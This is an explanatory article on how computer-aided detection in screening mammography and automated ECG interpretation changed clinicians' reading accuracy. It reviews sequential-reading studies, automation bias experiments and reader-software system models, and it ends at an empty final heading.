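# How computer-aided mammography and automated ECG interpretation changed clinicians' reading

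## What the two aids do and what a change in reader skill means

Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography is software that marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray for a human reader to check. Automated electrocardiogram (ECG) interpretation is software that measures a tracing of the heart's electrical activity and prints diagnostic statements next to it. Both aids reached clinics long before the neural networks that companies now sell for the same jobs. Hospitals were trying out ECG programs by about 1970, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first CAD system for screening mammograms in 1998. Researchers have therefore had time to study whether ordinary clinicians read better, worse or just differently with these aids.

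### Reading a mammogram with CAD

A screening mammogram is a set of X-rays of a woman without symptoms, normally two views of each breast. The reader, usually a radiologist, compares the breasts with each other and with any earlier films, looking for masses, calcifications (specks of calcium that sometimes accompany early cancer) and asymmetry. The reader then either clears the woman until her next screen or recalls her for further tests.

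Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, and readers miss some of those cancers. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) cites reviews of earlier films from women whose cancer surfaced between screens, which found a visible abnormality in 16% to 27% of cases. Some of these misses are search failures, in which the reader's eye never settled on the abnormality, while in others the reader saw it and dismissed it. Designers built computer-aided detection (CAD) to reduce search failures.

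In 1998 the FDA approved the ImageChecker M1000, from the Californian company R2 Technology. *Expanding Horizons* (Retson and Eghtedari, 2023) describes how it worked. A laser scanner turned each film into a greyscale image of about 6,000 by 6,000 pixels, which two detectors searched at the same time. The calcification detector looked for groups of at least three bright spots above a preset level. The mass detector looked for larger objects that had lines radiating from a centre and an edge where the brightness changed. Engineers trained the program on only several hundred mammograms, and it needed about six minutes to process one woman's four films.

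Normal breast tissue has many bright spots and crossing lines, so a detector of this sort finds many candidates, which the program has to rank. *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* explains that early CAD programs measured features people had chosen by hand, such as the roughness of a margin or the ratio of perimeter to area. Fixed rules then combined the measurements into an index, such as a probability of malignancy. If a candidate's score passes a threshold, the program places a mark, or prompt, on the image. In the ImageChecker version that Gilbert and colleagues used, an asterisk stood for a mass and a triangle for calcifications, and a higher score produced a larger symbol.

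The detection threshold determines how many false prompts the reader sees. Gilbert and colleagues set theirs to catch about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications, which produced an average of 1.5 false mass prompts and 1.0 false calcification prompts per woman. In their sample, 64% of normal mammograms had at least one prompt. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues cite another study's average of 2.06 prompts per case for the ImageChecker, so two prompts per mammogram is a fair working figure. Almost all prompts fall on healthy tissue. In a study cited in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

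*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) calculates how many false prompts radiologists would have to review for each extra cancer found with CAD. If CAD increased the number of cancers found by 20%, the most optimistic claim in the literature, it would find about one more cancer per 1,000 women. To find that cancer, the radiologist would have to look at and discount between 2,000 and 4,000 false prompts.

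The device was designed to be used after the radiologist's initial reading, according to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record of 26 June 1998. The radiologist interprets the films as usual, switches on prompts that mark regions of interest, checks whether they point to anything overlooked, and revises the decision if necessary. The device's labelling also warned users to pursue suspicious findings that the software had not marked.

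A reader who followed both instructions would miss no more cancers with CAD than without it, because a prompt could add a recall but a missing prompt would change nothing. So if readers do worse with CAD on the cancers it misses, they must be using the prompts in some other way, or searching less carefully beforehand because they know that prompts are coming. A study that records one reader's decision just before and just after the prompts appear would not detect this less careful searching.

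### Reading an ECG with the diagnosis already printed

An ECG machine records the voltage between electrodes on the limbs and chest and displays it from twelve standard angles, or leads. Each heartbeat produces a small P wave when the upper chambers activate, a tall, narrow QRS complex when the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, and a T wave when the ventricles recover. The program finds the beats, usually averages them into one representative beat to suppress noise, and locates the start and end of each wave. From those points it calculates the heart rate, the intervals between waves, the heights and depths of the waves, and the axis (the overall direction of the current).

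The machine then checks the measurements against rules. One classic rule for left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, is met when the depth of the S wave in one chest lead and the height of the R wave in another add up to at least 3.5 millivolts. Rules for detecting a heart attack check for abnormal Q waves and for a raised ST segment, the stretch of tracing between the QRS complex and the T wave. For each rule met, the machine prints a stored phrase with the tracing, often with a qualifier such as "possible" or "probable". The rules are a matter of choice. Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues (1989), in *Potential Benefits Of A Computer ECG Interpretation System For Primary Care Physicians*, noted more than 30 published sets of criteria for left ventricular hypertrophy, none of which detects more than 60% of cases.

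One tracing in their study came from a 53-year-old woman with an evolving heart attack in the lower wall of the heart. Two family physicians and two ECG experts, reading without the computer's text, all wrote that the tracing suggested an infarction. The program, a Marquette MAC II, reported a normal rhythm, a nonspecific abnormality of the ST segment and T wave, and a long QT interval. It listed heart muscle disease, electrolyte imbalance and drug effects as things to consider, but not infarction.

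A CAD prompt marks a place on the mammogram and leaves the reader to interpret it. An ECG printout gives an interpretation, phrased as a cardiologist might phrase it, without showing which part of the tracing led to it or which possibilities the program tested and rejected. The interpretation is also on the printout from the start, so Grauer and colleagues had to black out the computer's text to obtain an unaided reading. In ordinary practice the physician is supposed to check and correct the printout, a step known as over-reading, but the text and the tracing arrive on the same sheet and nobody can tell which the physician looked at first. The two aids reach the reader at different times, which is a reason for caution in applying findings about one to the other.

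### How widely clinicians used them

Money was a major reason CAD spread. In 2001, three years after approval, US radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD. According to Lehman and colleagues, radiologists were using CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population by 2008, and digital mammography with CAD made up 83% of all screening in the US registries they studied by 2012. They estimate that CAD cost more than $400 million a year and describe the evidence that it improved accuracy as sparse.

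Computers were already processing an estimated 15% of the roughly 100 million ECGs recorded in the United States in 1983. Grauer and colleagues, writing in 1989, thought the share had probably risen since.

### Measuring a reader

Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and 50 of them have breast cancer, which is close to the rate in the American data of Lehman and colleagues. A radiologist recalls 42 of the 50. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the reader correctly identifies, is therefore 84%. Of the 9,950 women without cancer, the radiologist clears 9,100 and recalls 850. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the reader correctly clears, is about 91%. The recall rate is 892 out of 10,000, or just under 9%, and only about one recalled woman in 21 has cancer. These figures are invented, but Lehman and colleagues measured similar values with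 CAD in use, a sensitivity of 85.3% and a specificity of 91.6%.

That leaves eight women with cancer whom the radiologist sent home. If their cancer is found before the next screen is due, it counts as an interval cancer, so the count depends on the time between screens. Lehman and colleagues followed women for at most 12 months, whereas British women in the study by Gilbert and colleagues waited three years between screens. The two countries' interval cancer rates are therefore not directly comparable.

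The example also shows why sensitivity is hard to measure in daily work. It depends only on the 50 women out of 10,000 who have cancer, and a single radiologist may read for years before seeing that many cancers. In the American data, 136 of the 271 radiologists read no mammograms linked to a cancer during the study period, so the researchers had to leave them out of the sensitivity figures.

Researchers get around this problem with an enriched test set, which contains far more cases of disease than a clinic would see. Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity of screening*, used 180 cases, including 60 cancers, 20 of which were interval cancers that a reader had originally missed. At the rate in the example above, finding 60 cancers would require screening 12,000 women. However, readers who see a cancer in every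 third case may search harder, or recall more freely, than those who see one in every 200th. Because of this, Gilbert and colleagues trained their readers on sets in which the share of cancers fell in steps from 25% to 5%, so that they would learn to dismiss prompts as they would have to in a real screening programme.

The correct reading is also harder to establish for an ECG than for a mammogram. A biopsy and a cancer registry can settle whether a woman had breast cancer, but many ECG findings have no such independent check, so researchers usually rely on the consensus of expert readers. The two experts in the study by Grauer and colleagues agreed completely on 25 of 115 tracings, though most of their disagreements made no clinical difference. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003), a review of the published evidence, reports that physicians of every specialty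 and the software made frequent errors, judged against expert readers, and that cardiologists disagreed substantially with one another. An error rate for ECG reading therefore partly measures how far readings differ from those of a particular panel of experts.

### Three meanings of a change in skill

People who ask whether a computer aid makes clinicians better or worse may mean any of three quantities, and a study that measures one may provide no information about the others.

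Accuracy with the aid is the sensitivity and specificity that the clinician and the computer achieve together on whatever mix of cases comes in. It matters most to a screening programme deciding whether to buy the software.

Readers' accuracy on the cases the aid gets wrong is a narrower measure. CAD gets a cancer wrong when it places no prompt at the site, even if it places prompts elsewhere on the mammogram. For a healthy woman, Alberdi and colleagues count any prompt as an error, so by their definition the ImageChecker was wrong about most of the normal mammograms that Gilbert and colleagues ran through it. The overall accuracy figure can hide a large effect on these cases. Suppose, for example, that CAD prompts 40 of the same 50 cancers.

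| | Cancers | Found without CAD | Found with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD prompts the cancer | 40 | 35 | 38 |
| CAD misses the cancer | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| All cancers | 50 | 42 | 42 |

On the cancers that CAD missed, the reader's sensitivity fell from 70% to 40% with the aid. A study that reported only the bottom row would show no effect from CAD, because overall sensitivity is 84% with or without it. A better program would move cancers from the second row to the first and raise overall sensitivity, but the reader would be no less dependent on it for the cancers it still missed.

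Psychologists call this kind of loss automation bias. A person using a computerised aid makes errors they would not have made without it, either by following its wrong output or by assuming that nothing is wrong when it flags nothing. The term comes from experiments with pilots in simulated flight, which Alberdi and colleagues review. It covers errors of omission, such as clearing a woman who has cancer because CAD did not mark it, and errors of commission, such as recalling a healthy woman because of a false prompt. With ECGs, a physician might overlook an infarction that the printout does not mention, or treat a patient for one that the program reported by mistake.

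The definition requires a comparison with unaided reading of the same cases, so a high error rate where the computer failed is not enough to establish bias. In a study by Gilbert and colleagues, readers who all used CAD recalled 82% of the women whose cancer had a prompt at its site and 15% of those whose cancer did not. This gap could be due to the readers' reliance on CAD or to the faintness of the unprompted cancers. Most of the unprompted cancers in that sample were found only after the screen in question, some of them years later, and many may have been close to invisible on the films. Separating these explanations would require people without prompts to read the same films.

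Retained skill is a clinician's accuracy in unaided reading after a long period of using an aid. Measuring it requires testing the clinician without the aid and comparing the result with the same person's earlier performance or with that of similar colleagues who never had the aid. An ordinary study of reading with and without CAD lacks this comparison, so it measures readers' current unaided performance but can't show how they would have performed had they never used the software.

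One can argue that the aids will improve readers' skill or that they will weaken it. Grauer and colleagues listed better interpretation by physicians among the possible long-term benefits of an ECG program, because a second opinion on every tracing might teach as well as correct. An editorial comment printed with their paper warned of serious clinical and legal errors if users came to depend on the printout alone. In a 1983 paper on industrial control, summarised by Alberdi and colleagues, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued more generally that automation leaves the operator to watch and to step in during emergencies, but takes away the daily practice that stepping in requires. Her point fits ECG reading better than CAD as the FDA approved it, because a radiologist who searches every film before turning on the prompts still practises the search. The 2003 review of ECG competency found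 no evidence-based minimum number of tracings for acquiring or maintaining the skill of reading them.

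## Studies that recorded a reading before and after the computer's marks

The earliest evidence in CAD's favour came from mammograms taken a year or two before a woman was found to have breast cancer. Researchers decided whether the cancer was already visible on the earlier film, then ran the software to see whether it marked the spot. Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, used this method to estimate how many missed cancers CAD would have marked. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, describe how the researchers checked, for each cancer, whether the program had marked it and how many radiologists working without the program had judged it worth acting on. Alberdi and colleagues note that the case for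 FDA approval drew on this work.

Calling a cancer "missed" takes a good deal of judgement. For a similar estimate in *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003), three radiologists reviewed 377 mammograms that had been read as normal or benign 9 to 24 months before the women's diagnosis. They recommended further tests in 313 cases, but the area that worried them matched the cancer found later in only 177. The study counted those 177 as missed cancers.

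An estimate of this kind is an upper limit, as the word "potential" in the title of Warren Burhenne's paper rightly suggests. A radiologist benefits from a correct prompt only if they distinguish it from the false ones and believe it. Researchers had to observe radiologists at work to learn whether they do so.

### Reading twice in the clinic

Most early clinical studies used sequential reading, in which the radiologist follows the FDA-approved order of viewing the prompts last and records a decision both before and after seeing them. The best known comes from the Women's Diagnostic and Breast Health Center in Plano, Texas, where Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey screened 12,860 women this way in about a year. Freer presented the results in Chicago in November 2000, and the paper followed in 2001. About 27% of the women were having their first mammogram. One of two experienced breast radiologists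 read each set of films without CAD, then immediately re-examined the areas marked by the CAD system, ImageChecker. It placed an average of 2.8 marks per woman, according to AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography*.

Oncology NEWS International's *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%* reports that the radiologists found 41 cancers at the first reading and another eight after looking at the program's prompts. The program also marked 32 of the first 41 but missed the other nine. All eight added cancers were early (stage 0 or I), which raised the share of detected cancers that were early from 73% to 78%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, and 38% of biopsies found cancer with or without CAD.

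Those recall rates imply that the prompts led radiologists to recall about 150 more women, of whom roughly one in 19 had cancer. About one in 20 of the women recalled without prompts had cancer, so the extra recalls were about as productive as the ordinary ones. That is better than the number of false prompts would suggest.

Ko and colleagues (2006) got a smaller gain from a rival system, the iCAD MammoReader. Over 26 months they read 5,016 screening mammograms without the software and then with it. Of 48 cancers, including three that developed within a year in women who had not been recalled, the first reading caught 43 and the second 45. The recall rate rose from 12% to 14%, or about 100 more women for two more cancers. Both were in situ cancers (still confined to the duct or lobule where they began), visible only as faint calcifications that the radiologist had not perceived. The program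 also marked a mass that the radiologist looked at and dismissed. The gain was about 5%, but catching one more or one fewer cancer on the second reading would have made it about 7% or 2%.

Birdwell and colleagues (2005) used the software in a university hospital. Morton, Whaley and colleagues (*Screening mammograms*, 2006) applied the sequential procedure to 21,349 mammograms from 18,096 women. Lehman and colleagues cite five clinical studies of this design. Freer's gain matches the 20% in Lehman and colleagues' calculation of false prompts.

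### The first reading as a stand-in for reading without CAD

Each of these gains is the difference between a radiologist's first reading and their final decision a few minutes later. This difference measures the effect of CAD only if the first reading is as good as it would have been in a clinic without CAD. The radiologists in Plano knew that the prompts were coming, which may have affected their first readings.

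When Freer presented the results, Robert Nishikawa of the University of Chicago suggested that the radiologists may have tended to overlook microcalcifications because CAD is so good at finding them. Freer thought that the program was better at finding calcifications than masses, and that its success with small clusters of calcifications had a profound effect on the results. If Nishikawa was right, the same radiologists would have found some of the eight extra cancers unaided in a clinic without the software. The study would then have counted as a gain from CAD some cancers that the radiologists missed on the first reading because they expected its prompts.

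Alberdi and colleagues describe a subtler route, which requires no lapse of attention. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint asymmetry that could go either way. Without CAD, she recalls the woman to be safe. With CAD, she knows the program's marks will follow, so she provisionally writes "no recall" and waits. If the program marks the spot, she changes her mind. If it doesn't, her provisional decision stands. She has searched the whole film and never withdrew a recall for lack of a prompt, but the woman's outcome still depended on the program.

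R2 Technology stated in the ImageChecker's labelling that "the potential for missed lesions is not increased over routine screening mammography" as long as users followed the label. Povyakalo and colleagues quote the sentence because their own findings appear to contradict it. The condition does not guard against cases like that of the radiologist with the faint asymmetry, who did use the device as labelled.

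Alberdi and colleagues cite observations of film readers who took the absence of a prompt as evidence against recall. They doubt that instructions can prevent this, because much of an expert's skill is pattern recognition that she can't put into words, and she may come to lean on the prompts without noticing. They suggest that the software could ask readers to mark every feature they mean to consider before it shows any prompts, though they expect this to be hard to enforce on a busy reader. A sequential study imposes a similar discipline, because the radiologist has to record a decision before seeing the prompts. Ordinary clinics that bought the software did not have to keep such a record, so the studies probably tested CAD under stricter conditions than those in which most women's films were read.

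The bias could also run in the opposite direction. A radiologist who knows that researchers will compare her first reading with the machine's may search harder than usual, which would make CAD look less useful than it is. Researchers cannot tell from the two readings alone which of these happened.

### The net change in sensitivity

A short formula shows what the sequential design leaves out. Let q be the share of cancers that CAD marks. Let u stand for a reader's sensitivity without CAD and a for the sensitivity with it, and let the subscripts m and n stand for marked and unmarked cancers. Overall sensitivity with CAD is q·a_m + (1 − q)·a_n, and without CAD it is q·u_m + (1 − q)·u_n. Subtracting one from the other gives:

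change in sensitivity = q(a_m − u_m) + (1 − q)(a_n − u_n)

The left-hand part is what CAD adds on the cancers it marks, and the right-hand part is what it adds or takes away on those it doesn't mark.

In a sequential study, u is the first reading and a is the final decision. If readers may not withdraw a recall, an unmarked cancer gets the same decision both times, except in the rare case where a false prompt elsewhere happens to lead to its recall. So a_n equals u_n and the right-hand part is zero. The same rule keeps a_m from falling below u_m. Such a study can show a gain or no change, but not a loss. The estimates from old films also leave out unmarked cancers, and they assume that the reader acts on every correct prompt.

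The Plano figures fit this pattern. CAD marked 40 of the 49 cancers, so q is 82%. The radiologists had found 32 of those 40 (80%) at the first reading and all 40 by the end, a gain of 20 points. The formula gives 0.82 × 20, or about 16 points. Sensitivity on the nine unmarked cancers was 100% both before and after, but only because the count left out any cancer that neither the radiologist nor the program picked out.

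The loss on unmarked cancers does not have to be implausibly large to cancel the gain on marked ones. In Taylor and colleagues' test set, the ImageChecker marked 45 of 60 cancers, or 75%. Suppose that CAD raises a reader's sensitivity by 4 points on the marked cancers and lowers it by 12 points on the rest. Across all cancers, the gain is 0.75 × 4 = 3 points and the loss is 0.25 × 12 = 3 points, so the net change is zero. The break-even loss is three times the gain at a marking rate of 75% and nine times the gain at 90%.

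If a reader searches a little less carefully when she knows that prompts will follow, a sequential study of her reading could still report a sizable benefit.

| Reading | Marked cancers (75%) | Unmarked cancers (25%) | All cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a clinic without CAD | 84% | 60% | 78% |
| First reading, prompts to follow | 80% | 48% | 72% |
| Final decision, after the prompts | 88% | 48% | 78% |

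A researcher who saw only the lower two rows would report that sensitivity rose from 72% to 78%, or about 8% more cancers found, but one who could compare the top and bottom rows would find no change. Real readers may not behave this way, but later experiments did measure losses on unprompted cancers, some larger than 12 points, and data from registries of routine American screening showed no gain in sensitivity with CAD.

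### Reader and machine as one system

The formula splits cancers into two classes. Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and Eugenio Alberdi, at City University London, had published a more general model in 2003, borrowing from engineering research on how different programs check each other's results. They treated the radiologist and the software as a single system that decides whether to recall the patient. Each cancer has a difficulty for readers (the chance that a randomly chosen reader, without CAD, would fail to recall it) and a difficulty for the machine (the chance that the program would fail to prompt it). The system's error rate is the sum of its error rates for each class of cancer, weighted by how common the class is.

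In this model, multiplying the average error rates of the reader and the program can understate how often both fail. Suppose half the cancers are obvious and half are faint. Readers miss 10% of the obvious ones and 50% of the faint ones, and the program fails to prompt 5% and 45%. On average, readers miss 30% and the program misses 25%. If these failures were independent, both would fail on 30% × 25%, or 7.5%, of cancers. But both fail more often on the faint cancers. Even if the failures are independent within each class, both fail on 0.5% of the obvious cancers and 22.5% of the faint ones, or 11.5% overall. The extra 4 points are the covariance between the reader's and the program's failure rates across the two classes, and they remain even if the reader heeds every correct prompt and is never misled by a missing one.

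A company can improve its program's average sensitivity and help almost no one if the improvement comes on cancers that readers seldom miss. Alberdi and colleagues conclude that designers would do better to tune a program to the cases readers find hard, even if its average performance falls somewhat. The proportion of each class of case also matters when applying a study's result to a clinic. The same software can have different net effects on the same readers, even opposite ones, in a set of films with many faint cancers and in a screening population with few.

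### What sequential readings measure well

Despite the gap in the formula, the clinical studies have strengths that most laboratory tests lack. The radiologists read real patients' films, with cancer as common as it normally is in screening, and their decisions determined which women were recalled. Each woman serves as her own comparison, so differences in age, breast density or reader skill can't explain why the second decision differed from the first. The number of extra recalls directly measures the burden of acting on the prompts.

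The software in Ko's study did not mark eight of the cancers that the radiologist found: five masses and three architectural distortions, in which the tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern without a clear lump. A radiologist who trusted the software's marks would be most likely to miss cancers like these.

There is good evidence that radiologists who check the software's prompts after clearing a film will occasionally catch a cancer. The evidence that a clinic without CAD would find more cancers by buying it is much weaker, because that also depends on the first reading.

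Cancers found because of the computer's marks are also rare. In Plano there was one for about every 1,600 women, or every 4,500 marks. In a later *AJR* study, summarised by Health Imaging, Nishikawa and colleagues reported a 9.9% increase in sensitivity with CAD and credited the software with making radiologists more vigilant. But they warned that radiologists who recognise only a third of the program's correct marks might have to read several thousand mammograms before finding it useful.

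## Experiments with missing or misplaced marks on mammograms

A sequential study can't show the loss in detection on cancers that CAD fails to mark, because that requires people who expect no prompts to read the same films. The group at City University London that modelled reader and software as a single system obtained such a comparison almost by accident.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) needed to estimate, for their model, how often readers miss a cancer that the program has also missed. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, they asked 20 film readers from three British screening centres to read 60 women's mammograms with the ImageChecker's prompts. The readers were twelve radiologists, seven radiographers trained to read films and one breast clinician, all of whom had taken part in an earlier UK study of the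 same software.

Thirty of the 60 women had cancer. R2 Technology supplied the films, and the researchers chose them so that the program failed on most of the cancers. It marked the right spot on 10, marked only other spots on 11 and marked nothing on 9. In the earlier study it had missed about 30% of the cancers. The researchers didn't want the readers to notice the change, so they matched the new set to the old ones where they could. For instance, they kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to the old level and raised the total number of cancers only slightly.

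The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% in the earlier study, where readers used the same software. Either the program's failures had misled them or the films were unusually hard. To find out which, the researchers recruited 19 other readers, also from three British centres, to read the same films without CAD, and they recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

| | Women | Correct with CAD (20 readers) | Correct without CAD (19 readers) | Difference |
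|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked cancers | 9 | 21% | 46% | −25 points |
| Incorrectly marked cancers | 11 | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| Correctly marked cancers | 10 | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% | −16 points |
| No cancer | 30 | 90% | 86% | +4 points |

The films were hard, since even the unaided readers missed more than half of the unmarked cancers, but the readers with CAD missed many more. For seven of the nine unmarked cancers, at most two of the 20 readers with CAD recalled the woman. In two of these cases none of them did, whereas six and four of the 19 unaided readers did. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for unmarked and incorrectly marked cancers, but not for correctly marked ones.

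### How much of the loss came from the prompts

The 9-point deficit on correctly marked cancers probably reflects some other difference between the two groups, because a correct prompt should not make a reader miss a cancer. If that difference applied equally to every kind of cancer, CAD's failures would account for the remaining deficits of about 16 points on unmarked cancers and 4 points on incorrectly marked ones. If the correct prompts helped at all, the other difference between the groups was larger than 9 points, and the losses due to CAD were smaller than these estimates.

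Subtracting percentage points also favours the theory that CAD did the harm, because weaker readers lose more points on hard cancers than on easy ones. Working with odds allows for this. A fall from 90% to 81% roughly halves the odds of a correct recall, from 9:1 to 4.3:1. The same proportional cut in the odds would lower the unaided readers' 46% on unmarked cancers to about 29%, leaving 8 points that could be due to the missing prompts. It would lower their 66% on incorrectly marked cancers to 48%, below the 53% that the readers with CAD achieved. Both methods show a loss on unmarked cancers, but the evidence for a loss on incorrectly marked ones is weak.

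The researchers could not assign readers to groups at random because they decided to recruit the unaided group only after seeing the first results. They describe the two groups as equivalent in experience and professional background, but the professions differed. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The unaided group had six breast clinicians and the other group had one. Radiologists were the most highly qualified readers in the earlier study, so the group with CAD was stronger on paper, which makes it harder to attribute the whole gap between the groups to the readers' skill.

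A difference in strictness is more plausible. The readers with CAD recalled fewer women of every kind, and cleared 90% of the healthy women, compared with 86% for the unaided readers. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a reader can tell cancer from normal tissue (d′) and how much evidence she requires before she says "cancer" (her criterion). Under the theory's simplest assumptions, if the unaided readers had been strict enough to clear 90% of the healthy women, they would have recalled about 60% of the cancers instead of 68%. Strictness could therefore explain about half of the overall 16-point gap.

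Readers with CAD cleared about 6 percentage points more of the healthy women without prompts than readers without CAD did, and about 5 points more of those with prompts, though only the first difference was statistically significant. CAD may have made readers less willing to recall women, since a blank printout is reassuring, but that effect should have appeared mainly among women without prompts. The pattern looks more like a general habit of the group than a response to the absence of prompts. The difference in specificity was also small enough to be due to chance.

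The researchers were more concerned that some of the cancers might not be visible at all. They showed six senior readers from the unaided group the 30 cancers again, told them where each one was, and asked what share of readers would recall the woman. The answers correlated closely with the unaided readers' recall decisions (0.84). The researchers set aside six cancers they judged probably invisible on a mammogram, four unmarked and two incorrectly marked. Of the other 24, the readers with CAD recalled 61% and the unaided readers 73%. The figures were 33% and 54% for unmarked cancers, and 55% and 67% for incorrectly marked ones. All three differences remained significant.

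After this correction, the loss on unmarked cancers is based on only five films. The correction may also be excessive. The published averages imply that the unaided readers recalled the six women with "invisible" cancers a little under half the time, but recalled only 14% of the healthy women. Either some of these cancers were visible after all, or the readers recalled the women because of something else on the film.

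The program's failure rate was hidden from the readers, which limits how far the result applies to clinics. In each 60-woman set of the earlier study, one or two of the mammograms without prompts came from women with cancer, and six to 11 came from healthy women. In the new set, nine came from women with cancer and 18 from healthy women. A reader who had learned that a blank printout usually means a healthy woman was now applying a much less reliable rule. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Eight thought the new films were as easy as the old ones or easier. Five found the prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

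The experiment measured what happens when a program that readers trust gets worse without their knowledge. In a clinic where the program's accuracy is steady, readers would have a better idea of when to doubt it, and the loss would probably be smaller. The set also had an artificially high proportion of cancers, but that can't explain the gap between the groups, because both read the same films.

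### Evidence from other trained readers

The City University group later found a loss in a study where the same 50 film readers read the same films with and without CAD, which avoids the difference between groups. For *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) went back to the paper forms from this earlier UK study, on which the readers had drawn each suspicious area on a diagram of the breasts. They compared the drawings with the prompts and with an expert's record of where the cancer was, concentrating on 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. These cancers had 82 visible features in total, and the program had correctly prompted 48 of them.

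With CAD, readers marked the correctly prompted features 1.6 percentage points more often than without it, and the other 34 features 4.7 points less often. They were also 2 points more likely to call a correctly prompted feature suspicious and 3.7 points less likely to call one of the others suspicious. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so on average CAD had no detectable effect on how readers judged cancer features. The loss on unprompted features was far smaller than the 25 points in the 2004 experiment, but it is more convincing evidence that prompts were the cause, because each reader was compared with themselves and the program failed at its ordinary rate.

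The drawings also showed that in about 13.5% of the decisions to recall a woman with one of these 45 cancers, the reader had not identified the cancer and was worried about something else. The share was the same with and without CAD. Such a recall may still lead to a diagnosis, but it is weak evidence that the reader saw the cancer. The 2004 experiment counted every recall of a woman with cancer as correct, so some of the 53% of incorrectly marked cancers that readers with CAD recalled may be cases in which a false prompt led them to the right decision by accident.

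Other researchers have reported similar losses. Zheng and colleagues varied the quality of the prompts in experiments published in 2001 and 2004. With this design, the same abnormality can be prompted in one reading and not in another, so its faintness can't explain a difference in detection, as it might in studies that rely on the program's own misses. Kunar and Watson (2023) report in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* that eight radiologists in one of Zheng's studies detected fewer abnormalities in areas without prompts. Taplin, Rutter and Lehman (2006) examined what happened when the software left visible lesions unmarked, and Alberdi and colleagues cite their paper as support for the link between missing prompts and lower sensitivity.

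### Searching less or trusting the silence

In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues suggested two reasons why a missing prompt might make a reader miss a cancer. Readers may search a film less thoroughly when the program has marked nothing on it. Or, like the radiologist with the faint asymmetry, they may find the abnormality, feel unsure about it, and dismiss it because the program didn't mark it. In the second case the reader uses CAD to help interpret an abnormality, although the manufacturer designed it only to help find one.

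The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Making readers search the whole film before they see any prompts should prevent the first kind of error but would do little about the second, because the reader has already found the cancer.

Observations of readers support the second explanation. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) describes about a month of watching film readers think aloud, some in trial conditions and some in everyday screening. One reader, looking at a dense breast, said that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go" but that she would now probably recall the woman. Others treated a missing prompt as evidence against recall. Over time the readers formed expectations about what the program would and would not mark, and they read with those expectations in mind. The researchers considered reduced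 attention plausible but found no evidence of it in their own studies.

The 2008 analysis of the drawings gives some support to the first explanation, because readers with CAD marked the unprompted features less often at any level of suspicion. If they had noticed the features as often as before and only judged them less suspicious, they would have gone on marking them at a low level. But a reader may not bother to draw a feature she has dismissed, so a missing mark doesn't prove that she never saw it.

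Trusting a lack of prompts can be sensible. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) point out in *Automation bias in medical decision making* that mammograms without prompts are nearly always normal. In the earlier example, 50 of 10,000 women have cancer. Suppose the program places no prompts on the mammograms of five of those 50 women and 36% of the healthy women, the share in the study by Gilbert and colleagues. About 3,590 women then have no prompts, and five of them have cancer. That is about one in 700, compared with one in 200 among all the women. A reader with little time could reasonably spend less of it on the mammograms without prompts.

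The program and the reader tend to miss the same cancers. Suppose a reader sees a faint shadow and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is cancer, and that the program marks 30% of harmless shadows like it. If the program marked 90% of cancers, the absence of a mark should lower her estimate to just under 2%. But if it marks only 55% of cancers as faint as this one, her estimate should fall only to about 7%. A reader who has learned how the program performs on average will be too reassured when it leaves a faint cancer unmarked, and faint cancers are where she most needs help.

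Eye-tracking can show more directly whether people search less. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, recorded the eye movements of 47 people with no training in radiology. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD May Result in Incomplete Image Observation* (2012), they looked for a letter T among letter Ls. With CAD they searched the images less completely, spending much more time on the marked areas and less on the rest. Ridley (2012), in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, reports that they got better at finding marked targets by roughly as much as they got worse at finding unmarked ones. A T is much less ambiguous than a shadow on a mammogram, so the task is well suited to detecting incomplete search but not to testing whether a missing mark leads readers to dismiss something they were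 unsure about.

Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested whether people search less thoroughly before any prompts appear if they know that CAD will follow. Their participants were not experts either, and their task imitated the order used in breast screening. According to Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people's eyes covered less of the image in the search before CAD than when no CAD would follow. This is the effect that Nishikawa suspected in the Plano radiologists.

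### Reading order, warnings and wording

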